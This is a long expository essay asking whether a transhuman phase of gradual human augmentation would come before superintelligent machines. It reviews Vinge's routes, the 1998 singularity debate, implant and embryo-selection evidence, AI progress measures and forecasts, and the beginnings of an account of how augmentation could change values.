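# Would a gradual transhuman phase before the singularity change human values and understanding?

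## What are the transhuman phase and the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transformation of the world that would follow the creation of minds more intelligent than any human. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. A transhuman phase is a possible earlier period in which many people gradually raise their own abilities with technology, but no mind far beyond the human level yet exists. Some writers expect such a period, while others think machines will far surpass human intelligence before it can happen. If the period comes, the people who meet the singularity may want somewhat different things from people today, and they may be able to understand events that earlier generations could not have followed.

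### People in transition

Augmentation is any technical means of raising a person's abilities beyond their usual range, such as a drug, an implant, a genetic choice, or software coupled so closely to its user that the two work as a unit. One example is a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Another is embryo selection, in which parents augment their future child by choosing among embryos using a genetic score that predicts a trait. Augmentation aimed at thinking, learning and problem solving is called intelligence amplification.

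Transhumanists favour using technology to remake the human organism. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, reports that they use "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, someone who aims to become posthuman and takes steps towards it. The aim seems unnecessary, since a man who accepts a memory implant to keep his job is also in transition, whether or not he wants to become posthuman. He is transhuman because his abilities go beyond the present human range while he remains recognisably human.

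"Posthuman" is harder to pin down, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, suspects that the word causes more confusion than clarity. He gives it a test anyway. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, which means a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He lists three general central capacities:

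- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention but also special faculties such as the understanding of music, humour or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to situations and to other people.

Exceeding human limits in one respect is enough to make someone posthuman. A person still vigorous at 170 with an ordinary mind would qualify. So a posthuman doesn't have to be a superintelligence, which is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A superintelligence could also be something that was never human.

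Bostrom also imagines how the transition would feel to someone going through it. At first you concentrate better, recall names when you need them and hear more structure in music. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play in a jazz band and work on a novel. You find new friends because football no longer seems the most important thing to talk about. He notes that these changes are still within the natural human range. Much later, you speak a language that has developed from English over a century and use it to share thoughts that unaugmented people could not have. The transhuman phase falls somewhere between these two stages, and Bostrom sets no sharp boundary at either end.

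### Vinge's claim and his four routes

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-backed symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He then tied himself to dates: he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a similar case, for superhuman artificial intelligence in the first third of this century. Vinge, though, did not rest his forecast on artificial intelligence alone. He saw four ways in which the thing could happen:

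1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users reasonably count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find means to improve the natural human intellect.

The interface and biological routes start from people who already exist, so on these routes augmentation is both a stage before the singularity and a way of reaching it. If people kept adding implants or drugs that each improved their thinking a little, at some point an augmented person would outthink the best unaugmented people in nearly every field. That person would be a superintelligence, though perhaps nobody could say exactly when the change happened. The transhuman phase would then have ended through augmentation itself, rather than because a laboratory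 switched on a superintelligent machine.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence might well be an easier route than building artificial intelligence. He argued that nature has already solved the hardest development problems in us, so building on human abilities should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He also believed that intelligence amplification was already under way without its developers noticing. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test. He recommended projects ranging from mixed human and computer chess teams to direct links into the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

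This idea of amplification is too broad to mark the start of the transhuman phase. If a workstation counts, the phase began decades ago. The phase is only worth arguing about if it means many people with abilities outside the current human range.

Vinge argued from evolution that smarter minds would transform the world. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, but humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, and so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than we do would have a similar advantage over us, and they could also make minds smarter than themselves, on a shorter timescale still. Vinge took this last step from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence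 explosion" would follow. This step assumes that improving a mind does not get harder as fast as the mind gets better, which critics later disputed.

Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". He doubted that speed alone would add much, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind, with minds that communicate at bandwidths far above speech and that copy, merge, enlarge or shrink parts of themselves. Uploading is the idea of scanning a brain in such detail that a computer could run it as a program and the person's mind would continue there. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, counted the most conservative form of uploading as only weak superhumanity, because running faster would not make the person's mind any greater in itself.

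### One word, several claims

The word "singularity" predates Vinge's essay. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s, apparently to mean ordinary technical progress that had become too fast for human affairs to go on as before. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technology. By the late 1990s people were using the word for both ideas and for others. The economist Robin Hanson tried to sort out these meanings in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum.

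The thirteen included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the writer Damien Broderick, the philosophers Bostrom and Max More, Anders Sandberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to bring about the singularity. They argued over whether human-level machines would quickly lead to superhuman ones, whether the world would then change in weeks or in decades, and whether ordinary people could understand any of the result. They mostly doubted Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge remarked in his replies that his earlier audiences had mostly doubted that a machine could equal a human.

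Bostrom complained that "singularity" stood for at least three separate things, which he called Verticality (technical progress so fast that its curve looks vertical), Superintelligence, and Unpredictability (nobody before the event can know what comes after it). If the first two come true and the third does not, we could say either that no singularity happened or that one happened and Vinge was wrong about it. Bostrom granted that this was a purely verbal question, but people who answer it differently will misunderstand each other.

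Broderick reported another three definitions of the singularity, which came from Sandberg. In the Transcension, people become something wholly different and unknowable through augmentation or uploading. At the Inflexion Point, the long S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by a singularity. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. Only the Transcension includes the transformation of people in its definition.

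Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including a crisis caused by complexity and a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a global superorganism. He found three main groups, much as Bostrom had: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

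One of the nine meanings is progress that becomes literally infinite, an idea that a simple growth model can explain. Let *X* be the stock of knowledge, growing as d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ, where *g* is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, *X* grows exponentially but is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, *X* reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think this could happen, but he thinks such a curve may describe growth fairly well for a while, until some factor outside the model takes over.

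Vinge used "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, not for infinity. He argued that superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He treated near-vertical growth as a plausible side effect. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and tried, unsuccessfully, to move the dispute to timing. By the middle of the list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson had concluded that Vinge's singularity amounted to the claim that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

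The thin version is the useful one for thinking about a transhuman phase, because it leaves open how fast the change will be and how much of it anyone will be able to understand. The complaint may still be fair when applied to a theory.

### Hard and soft takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from human-level to far superhuman intelligence. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, and whose beginning and end are even open to debate. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. The usual definitions are looser, allowing days or months for a hard takeoff and years to a century for a soft one.

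In 1998 Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff from fine-grained networks of computing devices first. His second was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle scenario in which people and machines grow into a single larger organism. He agreed that amplification might be slow to develop, but thought it could turn explosive once it worked, and could emerge from seemingly unrelated research without the public noticing. A slow start through augmentation therefore does not guarantee a soft takeoff.

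In the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky and Max More both expected a transhuman phase but disagreed about how it would end. Yudkowsky split the singularity into two stages. In the first, which he called the Horizon, the earliest transhumans begin to complicate history, wealth and progress speed up, and societies come under strain. This stage can last a generation. In the second, the transhumans write a self-improving AI, and the rest happens very fast. More expected nearly the opposite, a "Surge" in which superintelligence comes mostly from closer integration of people and machines and spreads at the pace of companies and economies.

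### Three questions

Whether augmented people or superintelligent machines come first depends on technology, money and law. Even someone who doubts that the transhuman phase will occur can ask how it would change people's values and understanding.

Value change is any lasting change in what a person or a society cares about for its own sake, such as when someone stops caring about privacy, but not when they switch to a cheaper brand. Value drift is value change that nobody chose and that earlier selves or generations would not endorse. Lock-in is a state in which one set of values stays fixed for a very long time. Whether a transhuman phase comes before the singularity affects both dangers. Bostrom argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. If he was right, it matters a good deal what those creators value by then. Vinge raised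 a similar concern about individuals in 1993. He wrote that a mind that is to live indefinitely must keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once great enough, with the soul it started as.

Understanding concerns the prediction horizon, the point in the future beyond which a given observer can no longer usefully foresee or understand events. Because the horizon depends on the observer, two neighbours in the same year may have different ones, and augmentation might move one neighbour's further into the future. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, preferred the term "concept horizon" because it implies an observer, and hence many possible points of entry. A person may also understand a new world well and still detest it, or share its values without being able to follow its conversation.

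### Two imagined histories

Neither of the following stories is a forecast. They keep the superintelligence the same and vary the people who meet it.

In the machines-first history, Ruth is a 30-year-old schoolteacher when a company's AI system passes the best human researchers in nearly every field. Her memory and attention span are the same as her grandmother's were. She and her friends use software by asking questions and reading the answers, and nobody she knows has an implant. An ordinary family and job shaped everything she cares about. Any adjusting she does comes after the AI has passed the researchers.

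In the augmentation-first history, the same system arrives thirty years later. By then Ruth has taken a drug that steadies her attention, then got an implant that lets her search her notes by thinking of them, then a better implant that lets her and her colleagues work out problems jointly. Each step felt much like the one before. She used embryo selection to have her daughter, who got her first implant at sixteen. At sixty, Ruth finds the novels she loved at thirty rather thin, and she spends her evenings on a kind of shared composition that her brother Tom thinks is a waste of time. Tom refused every augmentation, so he is as unaugmented as everyone was in the machines-first history, but he has spent thirty years among augmented people.

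Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians list, used the term "social shear" for the kind of separation seen between the brother and sister, in which some people push ahead, others hang back and others try to hold society together. When Finney and colleagues debated the idea, Hanson answered that economic growth had long been like this, with more new ideas than anyone could put to use. Tom's case tests that answer because he has declined a change to the mind itself, not merely a new product.

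Either history can have a hard or a soft takeoff. The two histories can also be mixed, for example if only the rich can afford Ruth's implants. In another variant, which follows Vinge's interface and biological routes, the first superintelligence Tom meets is his niece, Ruth's daughter. She and her friends keep augmenting themselves until some of them are superintelligent, and no separate machine arrives.

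## Would augmented people come before superhuman machines?

In the augmentation-first scenario, people get thirty years of steadily better implants before any machine overtakes them. Several early writers thought something like this was the natural order. The technology of late 2026 suggests that superhuman machines would come first. Implants let a small number of paralysed people move a cursor, and genetic methods take a generation to produce an adult, while AI systems improve noticeably every few months.

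### An interim of partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped to couple people and computers so tightly that the pair would think as no human brain ever had. The person would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, run them, plot graphs and find papers.

He got the idea partly from watching himself work. In 1957 he recorded the hours he counted as thinking and found that about 85 per cent of them went on getting into a position to think. For example, six experiments on speech in noise had used different measures, and he spent several hours converting their results to a common form. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He had studied only himself, and he said he hoped he was not typical.

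Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably do most thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of partnership between people and machines first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. By his count, that left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

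People still work with computers in roughly the way Licklider described, so the interim has lasted about four times as long as his main estimate. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) points out that the signs of rapid AI progress Licklider cited turned out to be false. One was a program that proved geometry theorems at about the speed of Brooklyn high school students. Impressive demonstrations like this can be a poor guide to when machines will surpass people.

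A scientist who works at a computer console has the same memory and attention as before, so an interim period of such work is not a transhuman phase.

### Transhumans first, or a surge

Yudkowsky seems to have made the plainest prediction of a transhuman phase in the 1998 exchange. He predicted a slow stage, the Horizon, followed by a fast one he called Transcend. The Horizon could begin with a "specialist" who exceeds the human range in only one area, perhaps after brain surgery. Smarter people would build better technology, which would make people smarter still. This process would be slow because each round depends on laboratory work and the pace of human lives. Once the transhumans had written a self-improving AI, the process would continue in software.

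Yudkowsky, though, thought that only one intelligent species in a thousand was built for a long Horizon, and that humans were not. He also feared the Horizon because he expected new weapons to appear during it, and he preferred a quick route through AI that would avoid it. In the list debate among Finney and colleagues, he claimed that with computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the atomic bomb's, he could have a machine of transhuman ability running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Augmented people were his fallback in case ordinary programmers couldn't do it. His view therefore supports augmentation coming first only if writing an intelligent program is too hard for unaugmented people.

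Max More's argument was better because it drew on how economies absorb new things. He wrote in 1998 that a lone superintelligence would need money, experiments and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. He argued that billions of augmented people in well-connected companies would matter more than one brilliant machine.

More developed this view in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In More's surge, people become posthuman in stages, and different people are at different stages at the same time. He thought it fairly likely that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence arrived. He expected superintelligence to come from networks of computers and their users, or from ever closer interfaces between the two, with biological augmentation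 helping in the early stages. He granted that a single runaway AI was entirely possible. His best guess for the posthuman transition was the middle of this century, no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100.

The surge involves a claim about order (people and machines combine before machines run away by themselves) and a claim about speed (the change takes decades). More's evidence supports the second much better than the first. He noted that businesses used computers for decades before productivity gains appeared in the mid-1990s, because companies had to reorganise first. Such friction would slow AI, but it would slow implants more, so software has the advantage if friction decides which comes first. A company can copy a better program onto a million machines in a day, but a better implant needs a clinical trial, a surgeon and a person willing to have the operation. Someone with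 an older model may need a second operation.

Kurzweil agreed that at least a surge was coming, in the first half of the century, and expected people to enhance themselves through close connection with technology. He called it conservative to expect that by 2029 scientists would have worked out the brain in enough detail to recreate its powers. Behind his dates lies a simple model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a given sum buys. If *V* = *c*₁*W*, and if knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so that d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*, then

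d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, as in the φ = 1 case of the growth model that Sandberg discussed. Kurzweil thought his data showed growth even faster than this.

These equations are about speed and apply equally whether the computing power ends up inside people or in a data centre, so they have no bearing on whether augmented people or superhuman machines would come first. Kurzweil's other premise may even count against him, since scientists who understood a brain well enough to recreate its powers would have at least as much of a design for an AI as for an implant.

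Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks humans and machines will become one, according to Vance in *The Merge*. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) describe his reasoning that continued progress in AI threatens to make people obsolete unless they augment themselves radically by merging with it. They add that the details of how this would happen are much less clear. The reasoning gives people a motive to keep up, but it isn't evidence that they can. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) concludes from a toy model that brain implants alone cannot match AI that improves exponentially, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that the brain's own capacity stays fixed.

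### Vinge's bet

In 1998, Vinge ranked intelligence amplification as less likely than a very hard takeoff among networked devices, and less likely than no singularity at all. He had once thought amplification might well be easier than AI. The two views are consistent, because the early steps of amplification may be easy while a person with a good workstation may still be far from superhuman.

Vinge's ranking favors machines less than it appears to. He gave no probabilities, and he tied amplification with Metaman, which also works through people, so he might have thought the two together likelier than his top choice. He also ranked routes to a singularity, not dates for the first augmented people, so many people could have augmented themselves by the time a network of devices became superhumanly intelligent.

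In Vinge's runner-up scenario, there is no singularity because software stalls. That would leave enough time to develop drugs, implants and genetic choices that augment people, although Vinge didn't draw this conclusion. Whether augmented people or superhuman machines come first depends heavily on how hard AI is to build, and there is far more evidence about that now than in 1998.

### What implants can do in 2026

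Neuralink's implant records signals from the parts of the brain that control the hands and arms, and software translates them into cursor movements. At first the user tries to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want it to. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications, reports 21 participants in January 2026, two years after the first operation. The trials are for people with paralysis or severe speech loss, and no health authority has approved the device for general use.

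Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed with accuracy. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10. Several participants have reached that range, and some have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, which the company says is better than most people without a motor impairment can manage.

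The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink now trains its software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants. In one test, engineers moved a model from one participant to another and kept 99 per cent of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) unchanged. It still did better than the second participant's existing decoder. If this result holds up, each new user could start from what the software learned from the others. Some participants already need only ten minutes of calibration a week, down from ten minutes a day. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest real progress.

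This is impressive as medicine, but it amplifies intelligence no more than a slightly faster mouse would. Bits per second measure how quickly someone can pick out targets on a screen, and slowness at that rarely stops people from solving a problem. The record is also only about a ninth of the modest 100 bits per second that Vinge hoped for in 1993.

Erler and Müller classify such devices as therapeutic enhancements. The devices are meant to restore a person's ordinary ability to use a computer, but they do so by letting the person control it by thought, which ordinary people can't do. An implant can therefore take someone slightly outside the normal human range without making them any better at thinking.

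Adding more electrodes to brain implants might not be enough to make people much more intelligent. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a forum essay by an advocate of that goal, rates brain-computer interfaces poorly. Its author estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a major effect on problem solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they go in. Worse, nobody knows how to write a program for the computer end that would do something useful for a thinking brain. The author thinks it more promising to connect distant areas of one brain, or the brains of two people, so that there are neurons at both ends, but these ideas are still only proposals.

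### What genetic selection can do

Embryo selection needs no implant. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a laboratory can give each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. How much higher could a child's IQ be if the parents chose the embryo with the highest score for IQ?

Suppose the score explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ across a population, and let σ be the standard deviation of IQ, which is 15 points by convention. The part of IQ that the score predicts then has variance *R*²σ². If people choose partners without regard to the score, half of this variance lies between families, and the other half lies within them because of the random shuffle of each parent's genes. Among one couple's embryos, the predicted part of IQ therefore has variance *R*²σ²/2 and standard deviation σ√(*R*²/2).

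Now let *n* be the number of embryos, and let *i*(*n*) be the expected value of the largest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring embryo will on average stand *i*(*n*) standard deviations above the couple's average embryo. The expected gain in IQ points is

*G* = *i*(*n*) × σ × √(*R*²/2).

With 10 embryos, *i* is 1.54. A score with *R*² = 0.05 gives 1.54 × 15 × 0.158, or about 3.7 points, and one with *R*² = 0.5 would give 11.5. Increasing the number of embryos to 100 raises *i* only to about 2.5, and the gain at *R*² = 0.05 only to about 6 points.

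Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the 11.5-point gain for one embryo in ten in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to *R*² = 0.5 in the formula, and no score comes close to that. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues used the scores available then and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. They also found that, in large families, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

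Scores have improved since then. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites one that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, which in the formula gives a gain of about 5.7 points with 10 embryos. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the formula assumes that any of the ten embryos would lead to a birth and that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers. It generally works less well between siblings, because it partly reflects the advantages of the homes that high-scoring parents provide, and siblings share a home.

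A gain of a few IQ points does not make anyone transhuman. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's full 11.5 points, a child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100 would have one of 111 or 112, as many people already do. Across a whole population the effect could still be large, particularly at the top end, but everyone would remain within the human range.

### Editing, engineering and drugs

The forum essay places most hope in germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high IQ. A laboratory might edit the variants in, or run many rounds of selection on cells before any of them becomes an embryo. If this raised the polygenic score for IQ by 10 standard deviations, and the score explained a ninth of the variance in IQ, then IQ itself would rise by 10 × √(1/9), or about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 50 points.

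The calculation holds only if tiny effects keep adding up far beyond the range of the data. Even if they do, a child who would have been average would end up with an IQ of about 150, a level that roughly one person in 2,300 already reaches. Only children whose expected IQ was already high would exceed the present human range. The author wants people seven standard deviations above the mean, which would require a considerably larger gain.

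Nobody can yet engineer embryos for much higher intelligence. The main obstacle is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. An egg or embryo with the wrong marks won't develop properly, and scientists don't fully understand which marks are right or how to produce them. Editing an embryo directly is possible, and in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV by changing a single gene, whereas intelligence depends on a very large number of variants, most of them with tiny effects.

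Editing adults' brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. The essay's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, because many genes have their effect before adulthood and many cells would never receive the edits. The editing machinery is difficult to deliver to the brain and can damage DNA.

Drugs are the only form of augmentation that millions of people could start using now, but they have the smallest effect. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled the results of many experiments and found small improvements from methylphenidate and modafinil and none overall from d-amphetamine. The forum essay calls drugs for thinking "weaksauce", partly because its author is looking for ways to produce geniuses. A pill that helps a tired person concentrate may be well worth having, but it isn't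 the start of a transhuman phase.

### How fast AI is moving

AI systems are improving much faster than any of these methods. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls this the system's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

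The January figures implied that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. METR then corrected recent values downward by up to a fifth. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The horizon is measured mostly on software tasks with clear goals, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can replace a person for two working days. Progress is still much faster than in augmentation, where nothing doubles even every four years.

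The laboratories' figures on AI doing AI research matter more than most benchmarks because the singularity is supposed to come from minds that improve minds. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

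In a less favorable outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Choosing what to try and judging whether it worked may be the part of research that Licklider reserved for people. With only two cases, it's hard to say how long people will still be needed for it.

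Forecasts of general AI differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80 per cent. To count as general AI, a system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

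None of these is a date for superintelligence. It might follow general AI within months if there is a hard takeoff, or it might take decades, in More's view.

### A child chosen in 2027

If a couple selects an embryo in 2027, the child will be born around the start of 2028 and turn 25 in about 2053. Scientists start doing independent work at roughly that age. Each date above can be converted to the child's age in the same way.

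| Event | Date | Age of the child |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | newborn |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | under 1 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | 19 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 22 |

By the latest of these dates, the child would be finishing a degree, with an advantage of perhaps five IQ points. Most of the workforce would have been born before selection began, so even universal take-up in 2027 would change only the youngest adults by then. Germline engineering would start later still, because researchers would first have to solve the epigenetic problem and convince a regulator that the children would be healthy.

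Methods that work on adults don't have this delay. If augmentation comes first, it will probably be through implants or adult gene editing, and both would need to become far more powerful. AI could help, as it already does with Neuralink's decoders. But an AI system that could work out how to make an adult brain much more intelligent would be nearly as capable as the best human researchers in a very hard field, so its help would tend to arrive just before superintelligence or just after it.

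The evidence favours superhuman machines arriving before augmented people, and well before them if the Metaculus dates are about right. If general AI takes until 2050 and superintelligence another twenty years, a real transhuman phase becomes possible, and selected or engineered children could reach adulthood in the middle of it. This slower timeline deserves some weight because nobody has a good record of predicting how long the last steps in AI will take.

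### Does an AI assistant count as augmentation?

An obvious reply is that augmentation may have come first after all, in software, since hundreds of millions of people already use AI assistants for thinking. Damien Sullivan made an early version of this argument in the debate among Finney and colleagues. Yudkowsky had described computer progress up to then as the work of "unenhanced" minds. Sullivan answered that engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and that even paper was an important cognitive enhancement.

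Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements from mere tools. An enhancement improves a person's functioning beyond the normal level or adds a capability that normal people lack, while a mere tool improves only the result. Someone who multiplies with a calculator gets the right answer but is no better at arithmetic than before. They use "intellectual augmentation" for both, a wider sense than "augmentation" has here. By their distinction, someone who asks an assistant for a legal argument and pastes in the answer has used a mere tool.

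Defenders of the assistant can appeal to the extended mind thesis, which holds that outside objects can become parts of a person's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark's conditions are that the resource is reliably available, and that the person typically uses it, more or less automatically accepts what it provides, and can easily get at the information when needed. Many people's phones meet these conditions. Erler and Müller imagine a man, Theodore, who always carries a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice. If the thesis is right, Theodore is reasoning well about ethics whenever the adviser is. Erler and Müller note that the thesis is controversial, and Theodore's case shows why, since if he were asked to defend one of his choices, he could only repeat what the device had told him.

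A good test is whether the person, while using the device, can follow the reasoning, notice a mistake in it and extend it in a new direction. Testing what they can still do without the device is too strict, because it would also disqualify Ruth's implants. Ruth passes if her implant lets her hold more of a problem in mind at once. Some software would pass too, such as a proposed "Socratic" adviser, discussed by Erler and Müller, that questions its users until they reach a sounder view by themselves. An adviser that supplies finished answers may instead weaken its users' reasoning, because people who stop practising a skill tend to lose it.

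Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes Neuralink's latest demonstration, in which a participant in its speech trial used the implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The implant only carried commands that anyone could give an agent with a keyboard, though the demonstration can easily be mistaken for the merger that Musk has in mind. The system was a prototype with one user, and the company has published no detailed figures on its speed or accuracy.

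Some uses of assistants are augmentation and many are not, but this matters less than it seems for the order of arrival. An assistant can add only what AI can already do, so the most powerful assistants and the most powerful independent machines improve together. A person with an assistant stays ahead of the machine alone only while the person still contributes something. In September 2026 people still did, to judge by how often OpenAI's researchers had to step in. Once people no longer contribute, their involvement only slows the machine down. If assistants count as augmentation, there is therefore a transhuman phase of a sort, but it ends at about the time when machines would have overtaken people anyway.

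### What a long halt would change

A halt in AI development could reverse the order if it lasted long enough. A pause of six months or two years would make little difference, since a child selected in 2027 would be about one year old at most when it ended. A thirty-year halt from 2027 would let the first selected children reach 29 and allow time for several generations of implants. If somebody solved the epigenetic problem by 2035, the oldest engineered children would be about 21 when the halt ended. Their advocate in the forum essay wants such people to exist before general AI, though whether anyone should deliberately delay AI is a separate question.

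A halt to AI development would give human augmentation more time, but time alone wouldn't be enough. Few people would have brain surgery just to control a cursor faster, and many countries might forbid germline engineering regardless of progress in AI. The effect would also depend on what the halt covered. A halt to all machine learning would stop work on the software that decodes brain signals and the methods that find patterns in genomes. Most of that work could continue if the halt covered only the largest general systems.

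A ban on building superhuman AI would also get harder to maintain. Yudkowsky expected the first transhumans to write the AI that ended the transhuman era. After thirty years of successful augmentation, some of the people under the ban would be better at building AI than anyone alive when the ban began, and they might need far less computing power to do it.

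## By what routes could augmentation change human values?

Values depend on people's emotions, how they spend their days, what they notice about themselves and whom they compete with. Augmentation could affect all of these, so an implant that improves someone's memory could also change what they care about, though it need not.

### Values, beliefs, means and tastes

Spencer Greenberg, the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, calls the things people care about for their own sake "intrinsic values", and philosophers also call them final values. Money is usually only a means, whereas some people value honesty for itself. Ruth, the schoolteacher from the two imagined histories, could change in any of these four ways, but only the last is a change in her final values:

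- Belief: she opposes implants for teenagers because she thinks they cause seizures. A large trial finds that they don't, so she drops her objection. She cares about teenagers' health as much as before.
- Means: she stops phoning her brother Tom and sends him messages that she composes by thought. She still wants to stay close to him.
- Taste: she goes off sweet wine and comes to like bitter beer. Either way, she wants a pleasant drink.
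- Final value: at thirty she thinks she should keep a promise to a friend even if nobody would ever find out that she had broken it. At sixty she keeps promises only when breaking them would cost her something, and she doesn't feel that she has lost anything.

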